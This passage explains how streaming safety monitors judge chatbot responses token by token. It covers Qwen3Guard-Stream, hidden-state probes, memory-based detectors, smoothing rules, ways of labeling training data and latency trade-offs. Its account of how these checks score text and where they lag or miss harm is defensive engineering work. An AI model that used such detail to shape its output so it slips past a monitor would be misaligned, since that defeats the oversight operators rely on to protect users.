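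Qwen3Guard-Stream saves time by storing its calculations for earlier tokens, so when token 41 arrives, it doesn't have to process the first 40 again. The Qwen team compared this with sending the growing response to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token response, Qwen3Guard-Gen processes 32 tokens, then 64, then 96 and so on, for a total of 1,760, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes 320. For a 3,200-token response, Qwen3Guard-Gen's total is about 50 times the length of the response. These figures leave out the prompt and assume that Qwen3Guard-Gen stores nothing between checks. In the team's measurements, Qwen3Guard-Stream's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's grew much faster.

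Judging unfinished text reduces accuracy somewhat. On the seven English sets of responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's average F1 is 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen's, depending on model size. These averages again use the better of the strict and loose modes on each set.

The main drawback is that the operator has to run a second language model. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter guard takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, and it has to process every token the chatbot writes. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a competing system from Alibaba, estimates that running a large guard as a second model can raise the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original. The advantage is that a separate guard needs only the chatbot's text, so a company can use one with a model it rents, or keep the same guard when it changes chatbots. If the two models split text into tokens differently,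 the program has to convert the chatbot's tokens into text and split that text again for the guard.

### Reading the protected model's own hidden states

The model being checked computes a hidden state at every token to choose the next one. A check can use these hidden states instead of having a second model read the same text. Xuan and colleagues did this with ShieldHead, a small neural network that runs alongside the part of the model that predicts the next token. It uses the model's last-layer hidden state to label each token safe or unsafe. ShieldHead added 0.4 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of the 48 milliseconds the model itself needed.

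For this to work, the hidden states have to contain information about harm, even though the model uses them to predict words. Xuan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden state of the final token alone. The classifier's average F1 was 76.7, which was 2.6 points higher than Llama Guard's.

ShieldHead's test of individual tokens is less convincing. Two annotators labeled 30 prompt-response pairs, marking the first unsafe token and everything after it as unsafe. ShieldHead scored an F1 of 84.7 and an accuracy of 78.0%. But 1,745 of the 2,694 tokens were unsafe, so flagging every token would have given an F1 of 78.6 and an accuracy of 64.8%. ShieldHead beat that baseline by much less than one would expect from its F1 alone, and 30 pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

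How well such a check works depends on the model it reads. Xuan and colleagues trained the same design on several models and tested each version on two sets of responses. The Gemma2-9B version averaged 84.3, while the Llama-3.1-8B version averaged 79.7. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the version for the much smaller Gemma2-2B averaged 83.6.

#### Adding a memory

ShieldHead judges each hidden state separately. A hidden state reflects the earlier text, but *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it mainly contains what the model needs to predict the next word, and that a harmful passage in the middle of a response may leave little trace by the end. The Kelp detector also keeps a running memory of the evidence so far.

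At each token, Kelp compresses the hidden state and combines it with the old memory to form a candidate for the new one. It then mixes the old memory and the candidate:

new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × candidate

The memory is a list of numbers, which Kelp fills with a summary of the prompt before the response begins. Kelp computes a value of *z* between 0 and 1 for each number. Suppose a number is 0.2 and its candidate is 0.9. If *z* is 0.1, the new value is 0.27, which is still close to the old one. If *z* is 0.8, the new value is 0.76, which is closer to the candidate. During training, Kelp learns when to update the memory slowly and when to replace it quickly. A final layer turns the memory into a score for each token.

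Kelp then pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it just moved, which Li and colleagues describe as a way to anticipate rising risk. But in use, the extra push is only 1/2,048 of the latest change, so it probably makes little difference.

*PGuard* tests more directly whether a memory helps, because it compares versions of the same system with and without one. On eight sets of responses, the version for Qwen3-8B averaged 81.5 without a memory and 84.5 or 85.8 with one, depending on the memory's design. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the averages were 79.5 without a memory and 83.3 or 86.0 with one. The better design was different for each model. But on prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and other weapons, the Qwen3.5-9B version without a memory scored highest.

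#### Reading several layers

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, each of which produces a hidden state. ShieldHead uses only the last layer's hidden state, but the information most useful for judging safety may be in an earlier one. PGuard reads several layers and calculates a weight for each one at every token. If the weights for three layers are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it multiplies their hidden states by those numbers and adds the results. It then computes a probability for each kind of harm and compares it with a threshold, with separate thresholds for each kind and for prompts and responses.

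PGuard can save time by reporting a score only every 10 tokens. Versions with a memory still update that memory at every token, so the next score reflects the text in between.

#### What the operator needs

These checks need access to the protected model's hidden states. A company that uses another company's model through an API receives only text, so it can't attach a check unless the provider installs one. The operator also has to train a new check for each model, since the same number in a hidden state can mean different things in different models. Training can be quick, though, and Li and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on about 9,000 examples in roughly an hour. They could also train it on responses written by other models with only a small loss in accuracy, so an operator doesn't have to collect and label new responses for each model.

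Access also affects timing. A token has no hidden state until the model processes it, and the same calculation produces the probabilities for the next token. To check a token's hidden state before the user sees the token, the program has to hold the token for one step.

A check that reads the protected model can have about the same F1 score as a separate guard but wrongly flag more harmless responses. In *PGuard*'s tests, its best version for Qwen3-8B averaged an F1 of 85.8 on responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode averaged 83.0. But on two sets of harmless responses to sensitive-sounding questions, PGuard wrongly flagged an average of 4.5%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream only 0.45%. Both tests were run by PGuard's developers, and both of PGuard's results depend on the thresholds they chose.

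### Linear probes

The simplest learned check has no memory and no hidden layers of its own. Anthropic uses one in the system described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where it decides which exchanges a larger classifier should examine. The system, published in January 2026, is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At token *t*, the probe computes

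*p*(harmful | text up to *t*) = σ(*W*<sup>⊤</sup>ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*)

Here ψ<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of numbers taken from the protected model, *W* is a list of learned weights of the same length, and *b* is a learned number. The probe multiplies each number in ψ<sub>*t*</sub> by its weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The total is a logit, which the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns into a probability.

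Suppose ψ<sub>*t*</sub> has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and *b* is 0.2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, which gives a probability of about 67%. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. It is called linear because each number contributes in proportion to its size, so the probe can't learn, for example, that two features are harmful only in combination. It relies on the protected model having already computed such combinations.

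#### Reading every layer

A probe can read one layer or join the hidden states of several layers into one long list. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past a model's safeguards to obtain information about these weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer.

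At this setting, the all-layer probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. An average over ordinary chats can therefore hide a problem that mainly affects scientists. The 7,000 attacks were recordings of earlier attempts, so the 1.4% does not measure how well the probe would work against people who could adapt to it.

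#### What a probe costs

For each number it reads, a probe does one multiplication and one addition. If the protected model has *L* layers with *d* numbers in each hidden state, reading all layers takes about 2*Ld* operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. The probe needs about 21,000 times fewer. The protected model's exact dimensions barely affect this comparison, because even if the model had twice as many layers and twice as many numbers per layer, the probe would need only about 1.5 million operations.

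In practice, the saving is smaller than this ratio suggests, because much of the time goes to moving data and coordinating the processors. *PGuard* reports that its version without a memory, which does more than a linear probe but is still very small, at first reduced the system's output in tokens per second by 2.4% to 3.7%. Combining small calculations, skipping unneeded scores and no longer making the main model wait for the check cut the loss to between 0.2% and 1.2%. Kelp added 0.43 seconds to a response that took 22.7 seconds to write, or 1.9%. These slowdowns are still small compared with that of running a second large model.

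### Why one high score is not enough

If a check stops a response as soon as any token scores above the threshold, one mistakenly high score ends a harmless answer, however low the other scores are. This can happen when a word is often associated with harm, such as "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses.

A detector that works at the last token is not always safe to use at every token, as results from Li and colleagues show. They tested their own versions of several earlier detectors, using either the score at the final token or the highest score anywhere in the response. On WildGuard, a set of text conversations, ShieldHead's F1 fell from 58.5 with the final-token score to 33.1 with the highest score. With the highest score, ShieldHead and two versions of another detector all reached 71.0 on MMSafetyBench, which pairs text with images, and 74.6 on FigStep, a similar test. Different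 detectors are unlikely to match so closely on two tests unless they flagged the same responses, and the simplest explanation is that they flagged every response at some point. The original developers' versions might have done better.

When Li and colleagues added only Kelp's memory to a basic detector, its F1 on WildGuard rose from 24.1 to 84.3 at the final token, but just from 49.8 to 50.9 when any token could trigger a flag. The any-token F1 reached 83.3 only when they also trained the detector to keep its scores steady.

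#### Two flags in a row

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response at a token only if it has labeled both that token and the one before it unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team uses this rule to filter out isolated labels of either kind. Engineers call this debouncing, a term from electronics, where it means ignoring the rapid on-off signals of a switch that has just been pressed.

#### Averages

Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits instead. During training, the score at each token is the mean of the logits for the latest 16 tokens. In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average:

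new average = α × latest logit + (1 − α) × old average

The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the average responds. This formula requires storing one number per response, whereas a 16-token mean also requires storing the recent logits. An old token's influence shrinks at every step but never reaches zero.

The following example applies both kinds of rule to ten tokens. Token 3 is a harmless word that gets a high score, and the harmful passage starts at token 6. The threshold is a logit of 0, or a probability of 50%. To fit the example into ten tokens, the sliding mean covers four tokens instead of 16, and α is 0.4.

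| Token | Logit | Two flags in a row? | Mean of latest four | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | no | – | −3.0 |
| 2 | −2 | no | – | −2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | no | – | −0.4 |
| 4 | −4 | no | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 5 | −3 | no | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| 6 | 3 | no | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −1 | no | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 3 | no | **0.5** | **0.9** |
| 9 | 2 | **yes** | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 | yes | 1.75 | 2.0 |

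Without smoothing, the check would stop the response at token 3, before anything harmful had appeared. Both averages stop it at token 8. Qwen's rule stops it at token 9, because the low score at token 7 interrupts the run. Harmful sentences also contain ordinary words such as "the" and "with", so a check that gives those words low scores could keep restarting the count, whereas an average can stay high through one low score.

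Qwen's rule can also wrongly flag a response when a harmless word, such as "overdose", is split into two tokens and both get high scores. A 16-token mean is much harder to trigger this way. If the other 14 tokens each have a logit of −3, the two halves of the word would need logits averaging more than 21 to bring the mean above 0.

But a longer window responds more slowly to real harm. Suppose the logits change from a steady −3 to a steady 3. Qwen's rule flags the second harmful token, while a 16-token mean rises above 0 only at the ninth. An exponential moving average with an α of 2/17, a common choice for approximating a 16-token mean, does so at the sixth. It gives more weight to recent tokens, which makes it faster but more sensitive to a single spike. An operator who trains with one average and deploys the other should therefore set the threshold using the one it deploys. Cunningham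 and colleagues used the exponential moving average when they evaluated their probe.

One token can change an average of logits by any amount, because a logit can be any size. If the program averaged probabilities instead, a single token could raise a 16-token mean by at most 1/16. The difference between a token that is probably harmful and one that is almost certainly harmful would then affect the result less.

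A detector with a memory can learn to do some of this smoothing itself. *PGuard* measured how many of the responses flagged by its detectors had at least 50 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5. About 93% did when the detector had a memory based on moving averages, compared with 60% to 69% when it had no memory. Steady scores make a check less likely to react to one odd word, but a detector can also be consistently wrong, and this test did not separate correct flags from false alarms.

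## How is a check taught to judge an unfinished answer?

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and most public safety datasets have one label for each whole response, but a token-level check has to judge every prefix of a response. Suppose a chatbot writes two answers about poaching, and both begin by saying that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. The first goes on to discuss conservation, while the second continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide to poaching. The same opening then appears in both a response labeled harmless and a response labeled harmful.

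The simplest solution, called label broadcasting, is to give every token the label of its response. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if half of the training responses with a given opening are harmful, the classifier minimizes its error by giving that opening a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Another shortcut is to train a classifier on complete responses and run it on prefixes. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built Kelp, measured how this affects false alarms in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them in full, but 36.8% when it read them as growing prefixes. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 1.9% to 20.8%.

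People can't easily supply the missing labels. The Qwen team notes that annotators often disagree about which token begins the harm, so for its timing test it asked them to mark only the first harmful sentence. *NExT-Guard* adds that token labels are especially hard to produce in fields such as law and medicine, and that a new policy means labeling everything again. Developers have therefore looked for ways to generate token labels automatically or do without them.

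### Sampling continuations

To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team took responses already labeled unsafe or controversial and searched each one for the token where the harm begins. For each prefix of a response, several language models generated continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classified each completed text. A prefix passed this first test if at least 85% of its completed texts were unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in early experiments.

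This test alone would place the start of the harm too early, because if a user has asked for something dangerous, language models may write dangerous continuations even when the answer so far is only "Sure". The team therefore added a second test. They had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, read the prefix and decide whether it was already unsafe, and instructed it not to guess what came next.

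The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. The team labeled all earlier tokens safe and gave the boundary and everything after it the response's original label. In the poaching guide, the boundary would probably fall after "However", once the instructions had begun. Any harmless advice at the end of the guide would still be labeled unsafe. This labeling makes sense for a check that stops a response at the first flag, since the check never reaches the later text.

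In about 86% of 813 harmful responses, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the sentence that people had marked. But Kavumba and colleagues, who used the same test, report that the marked sentence is the response's first sentence in 91% of cases. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a check handles answers that turn harmful later.

### Labeling words by their part of speech

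Li and colleagues used a cheaper method to build FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for each word. They first tried to find harmful words by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave to each word. They also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they used grammar instead:

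1. A language model labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The team discards any response whose own label conflicts with its sentence labels.
3. In each harmful sentence, a program marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words count as harmless.

In a guide to fraud, the sentence "Put the letter in a plain envelope" would have four words labeled harmful: "put", "letter", "plain" and "envelope". All four are innocent elsewhere, so the detector has to learn to use the context. "Put" is labeled harmful even though it comes before the sentence's topic is clear, so training on these labels also teaches the detector to predict a little of what comes next. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful.

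The second step probably makes the dataset easier than real traffic. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless responses, but the finished dataset has 16,245, 45% fewer. The only filter they describe removes harmless responses that contain a sentence labeled harmful. Those responses are the most likely to cause false alarms during streaming, and they are missing from both the training and test data.

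#### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train a detector called the Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM. During training it has two classifiers. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole response from its last token. The team wanted the two to agree, so it added a penalty for calling a response harmful without finding a harmful token in it. If *r* is the score for the response and *m* is the highest score of any token, the penalty is

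−log(1 − *r* + *r* × *m*)

If *r* is 0.9, raising *m* from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the penalty from about 1.27 to 0.09. The penalty is large only when *r* is high and *m* is low, so a low *r* keeps it small even if some token has a high score. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter detector caught fewer harmful responses (92.4% instead of 97.2%) but also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones (0.7% instead of 2.3%).

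After training, Li and colleagues remove the whole-response classifier. The remaining classifier stops a response once it has flagged *k* tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. As *k* increases from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 84% to 98%, while recall drops from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

The three sizes of SCM reach macro F1 scores of 95.6 to 97.9, where macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. On average, they read 18% of a harmful response before stopping it. About half of the stops come within the first 10% of the response, and more than 80% within the first 30%. The best classifier that reads complete responses scores 98.2, so stopping early seems to reduce accuracy very little on this dataset.

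SCM's F1 for harmful responses was 97.2 on FineHarm, but it averaged only 74.5 when the *NExT-Guard* team tested it on three public sets of responses. Some of that gap comes from differences in policy, which affect every guard, but FineHarm's filtering may also have contributed. Li and colleagues warn that parts of speech can't capture every kind of harm and that SCM may make mistakes on content its training data doesn't cover.

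### Weighting the tokens that look harmful

Cunningham and colleagues don't label tokens at all. They train their probe on labels for whole exchanges, but change how much each token counts towards the probe's error. If *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probe's smoothed logit at token *t* and *y* is the label of the exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

loss = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> × BCE(*y*, σ(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>))

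*w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*t*</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*s*</sub> / τ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard measure of error that is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The weights *w*<sub>*t*</sub> add up to one, and tokens with high logits get most of the weight. A very small τ puts almost all the weight on the token with the highest logit, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

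Suppose an exchange has only three tokens, with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe thinks the first two are harmless and the third is harmful. The loss then depends on the label of the exchange:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low score for the harmless opening and high score for the harmful ending are both correct. Equal weights still penalize the low score on the opening, but softmax weights hardly do. This solves the problem of the shared opening, because the probe can give it a low score whichever way the response ends. If the exchange is harmless, the high score on the third token is a false alarm, and softmax weights make its contribution to the loss about three times as large. The larger penalty suits how the probe is used,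 since one flag is enough to block the rest of a streamed response.

The weights have to depend on the logit's sign as well as its size. If a logit of −4 got as much weight as a logit of 4, the probe would again incur a large penalty for correctly classifying the opening as harmless.

To test the loss, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without it and set them all to the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, so that none could do better simply by flagging more chats. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither softmax weights nor smoothed logits. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best.

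The loss only requires the probe to be confident somewhere in a harmful exchange, not necessarily where the harm begins. If harmful answers in the training data often begin with the same cheerful phrase, the probe could learn to flag the phrase.

### Refining the estimate of where harm begins

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with response labels, but turns them into a separate target for each token. Its detector reads the protected model's hidden states, selecting which layers to use at each token. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1. After each pass, *ADTGuard* uses the detector's scores to estimate where the harm began.

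The method looks for the places where the score rose. It adds up all the rises in a response and calculates what share of the total had occurred by each token. If *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is that share at token *t*, the next target is

*q*<sub>*t*</sub> = β + (1 − β) × *c*<sub>*t*</sub>

The number β starts at 1 and falls as training goes on, so the targets depend less on the response label and more on the estimate. This is how it would work on a harmful response of five tokens when β has fallen to 0.2, counting rises from the second token on:

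| Token | Score in the last pass | Rise | Share of all rises so far | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | – | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The detector no longer has to label the first two tokens as harmful. All tokens of harmless responses keep a target of 0, which helps lower the scores of openings that harmful and harmless responses share.

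The detector can reinforce its own mistakes during training. If its score jumps at an alarming but harmless word early in a harmful response, the next training target will also jump there. Harmless responses that contain the same word can correct the error, but only if the training data has enough of them.

Wei and colleagues report that ADTGuard, which has about 16 million trainable parameters, matched or beat earlier safeguards on several benchmarks, measured mainly by F1. They trained a separate detector for each dataset, so the scores measure how well ADTGuard works when the training and test labels follow the same policy.

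### Reusing a guard trained on whole responses

*NExT-Guard* is based on the idea that when a guard trained on complete responses processes a partial one, its hidden states already contain evidence of harm. If so, developers only need to find that evidence. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For example, a feature might be active mainly in text about violence.

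The team runs the guard on a set of safe and unsafe samples and records the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in each sample. It then scores feature *j* by how well it separates the two groups:

*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

A feature that averages 3 in unsafe samples and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, gets a score of 2. The team typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. While a response streams, the check multiplies each feature's current value by *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, adds up the results and stops the response if the total passes a threshold. The method needs no token labels, and a new policy requires only a new set of labeled samples.

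The team calls the method training-free because developers can use a public autoencoder made for the guard's base model. For its own experiments, however, the team describes training an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-Gen.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, while the best of the other streaming checks, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, averaged 77.0. Nearly all of that lead comes from SafeRLHF, the test set on which other studies also disagree widely:

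| Response F1 | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 |

Without SafeRLHF, Qwen3Guard-Stream would be ahead by 1.6 points. The team chose NExT-Guard's features using samples from public safety benchmarks, so NExT-Guard may have had the advantage of learning from labels similar to those in the test. The results still suggest a check can reach about the same F1 without token labels as with them.

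### Should a check detect harm or predict it?

Qwen's labels mark the point where the text becomes harmful. StreamGuard, the check that Kavumba and colleagues built, instead learns to predict how harmful the finished response is likely to be. For each prefix they selected, four language models wrote four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard-Gen gave every completed text a score between 0 and 1. The training target for the prefix was the average of the 16 scores. At the end of the response, the target was the original label.

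If 12 of the 16 completed texts score 1 and the others score 0, the target is 0.75. Qwen's method would label the same prefix safe, because 75% is less than 85%. Even if every continuation were harmful, Qwen's method would label the prefix safe if the judge found nothing harmful in it yet. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a check that looks for existing harm may let it pass. StreamGuard is meant to give it a high score.

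Label broadcasting is also a crude kind of prediction. If half of the training responses that share an opening are harmful, 50% is a correct forecast for the training data. But training sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful responses than ordinary traffic, so the forecast would be much too high in deployment. StreamGuard replaces the single ending in the dataset with 16 new ones, so the estimate depends less on how one response happened to end.

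Producing the targets takes a lot of computation, since sampling at every token of a 300-token response would require 4,800 continuations. Kavumba and colleagues found that they could sample at each of the first 64 tokens and only every eighth token after that without lowering average F1, which would reduce the number to about 1,500. They could also reuse the targets to train guards that tokenize text differently, because each target belongs to a piece of text rather than to a numbered token. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way missed 3.5% of the harmful responses in the timing test and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones in XSTest-Resp.

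#### What prediction gains and costs

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one.

| Check | Average response F1 | Flagged on time | Missed | Harmless responses flagged (XSTest-Resp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard-8B | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
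| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 80.4 | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard-3B | 81.0 | 92.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 81.0 | 91.0% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard caught more harm with about the same number of false alarms. The 3-billion-parameter version also caught more than its closest rival but wrongly flagged more harmless responses. The checks use different base models and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of prediction.

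A better test compares versions of StreamGuard-8B that differ only in how they combine the 16 scores. Using the highest score trains the check to predict the score of the worst continuation, and using the lowest trains it to predict the score of the best.

| Training target | Average response F1 | Flagged on time | Missed | Harmless responses flagged (XSTest-Resp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
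| Average score | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Going from the lowest score to the average raises the share flagged on time by 10 points and false alarms by only 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. Going from the average to the highest raises the share flagged on time by 2.5 points and false alarms by 2.3 points. So some prediction improves timing here with almost no increase in false alarms, but a check trained on the highest score starts to flag answers because of words the model would never have written. The timing test can't detect that problem because all of its responses are harmful, so no flag counts as too early.

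The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write them, the finished check flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses on time and 5.2% of the harmless ones. With only a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. A prefix that usually leads to harm when one model continues it may lead to a warning or a refusal when another does. StreamGuard could therefore raise more false alarms with a cautious chatbot than with one that resembles the models that wrote the continuations.

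#### When an early stop is a mistake

*NExT-Guard* compares where three checks intervened in 300 responses with where people marked the first harmful token. NExT-Guard's stops followed roughly the same pattern as the human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to stop before the harmful content appeared. This is surprising for Qwen3Guard-Stream, since its labels are supposed to exclude prediction.

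*NExT-Guard* treats the early stops as a sign that these checks overreact to single words. But the responses did become harmful, so the checks could equally have predicted the harm correctly. Someone who only wants to block harm that has already appeared would count an early stop as an error, while Kavumba and colleagues would probably count it as a success. To tell whether a check predicts well or overreacts, one has to measure how often it also stops responses that stay harmless.

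#### Using prediction to avoid false alarms

FreoStream, built by Wang and colleagues, uses prediction for the opposite purpose. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model first judges each token as usual. When it flags one, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". For example, a flag on the word "overdose" would not stop the response if the second version predicted a passage about prevention and judged it safe.

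To train the second version, Wang and colleagues cut responses off at random points and had GPT-4o summarize what might follow and give reasons for a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the team discarded poor matches, along with reasoning that led to the wrong verdict.

The team tested FreoStream, with GPT-4o as the protected model, on four sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive and four kinds of attack. "Wrongly refused" is the average for the harmless requests, and "attacks that succeeded" is the average for the attacks.

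| Check | Wrongly refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| FreoStream without the prediction step | 28.7% | 12.0% |

The prediction step cut wrongful refusals by about three-quarters and raised the attack success rate by only 0.5 percentage points. It can't catch anything the first model misses, because it runs only after that model flags something. FreoStream's better defense against attacks comes from further training of the first model. Without this training, attacks succeed 17.1% of the time, almost the same rate as with the original Qwen model.

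Wang and colleagues credit that improvement to a method that takes the part of the reasoning data relevant to safety and uses it to train the first model. In training, each example suggests a direction in which to change the model's weights, called a gradient. If **g**<sub>s</sub> is the gradient from ordinary token-labeled examples and **g**<sub>r</sub> is the gradient from the reasoning examples, the method keeps only the part of **g**<sub>r</sub> that lies along **g**<sub>s</sub>. With the team's settings, the update is

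**g** = **g**<sub>s</sub> + *c* **g**<sub>s</sub> = (1 + *c*) **g**<sub>s</sub>

In the formula, *c* measures how much the two gradients agree. The reasoning data changes the size of each update but not its direction, so much of the improvement may come from the extra token-labeled examples, which Wang and colleagues made from harmful prompts rewritten as attacks. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B supplied the token labels, so FreoStream also learned some of that model's criteria for where harm begins.

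FreoStream's verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens before it gives the second verdict, and the chatbot keeps writing in the meantime. If the first flag was correct, the user may read more of the harmful passage before the response stops, unless the program holds the text back.

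## How much should a check read before text reaches the user?

The model keeps generating text while a check runs, so the operator has to decide how much of the new text the user can see. The operator can hold the whole response until the check has finished, release each token once it passes, release the text in checked chunks, or show all text immediately and check it in the background.

Suppose a chatbot writes 160-token answers at 40 tokens per second, so each answer takes four seconds. Checking a chunk or a whole answer takes 36 milliseconds, the average Yu and colleagues measured for SentGuard, their sentence-level check. Checking one token takes 2.33 milliseconds, the time Wei and colleagues measured for ADTGuard. In one harmful answer, the harm starts at token 84, but the check can't detect it before token 90. The table compares the four arrangements, using ten-token chunks and ignoring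 network delays and the time the model needs to read the prompt.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Harmless answer complete | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | 0 |
| Release each checked token | 0.03 s | 4.37 s | 6 |
| Release checked chunks | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | 0 |
| Show at once, check every ten tokens | 0.03 s | 4.00 s | 8 |

Releasing text in chunks exposes less harmful text here than releasing single tokens, because tokens 84 to 90 all fall in one chunk, which the program is still holding when the check flags it. If the harm had started at token 78, the user would have seen three harmful tokens at the end of the previous chunk.

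### Holding the whole response

If a check reads the whole answer before any of it reaches the user, the user sees a refusal or an error message in place of any harmful answer it catches. But every user has to wait for the whole answer to be generated. At 40 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer would take 25 seconds to appear.

Two open-source toolkits for adding checks to chatbots, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI's Guardrails, work this way by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this setting for uses where compliance is critical.

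NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports how long the first token took to arrive. Without streaming, it took 3.68 seconds on average and 7.42 seconds at worst. With streaming, it took 0.55 seconds on average and 0.93 seconds at worst. The streaming test displayed text before checking it, so its times include no wait for a check. If a product checked each chunk before showing it, the wait would fall between these two results.

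### Releasing each token once checked

ADTGuard checks each token before the user sees it. Wei and colleagues measured the delay on a 1,024-token response to a 1,000-token prompt, using Qwen3-8B. The check raised the total time from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%. This adds 2.33 milliseconds per token, which a user would hardly notice.

With this arrangement, some harmful text can reach the user because a check often needs several harmful tokens before its confidence is high enough to act. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row, and by then the program has already released the first. A check that averages its scores over 16 tokens can take longer. When a check acts, the answer breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

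An operator can keep users from seeing much of the harmful text that precedes a flag by holding back the latest few tokens. If a check usually needs nine harmful tokens to flag the text, a buffer of eight would hide the first eight. At 40 tokens per second, that would delay the text by only 0.2 seconds.

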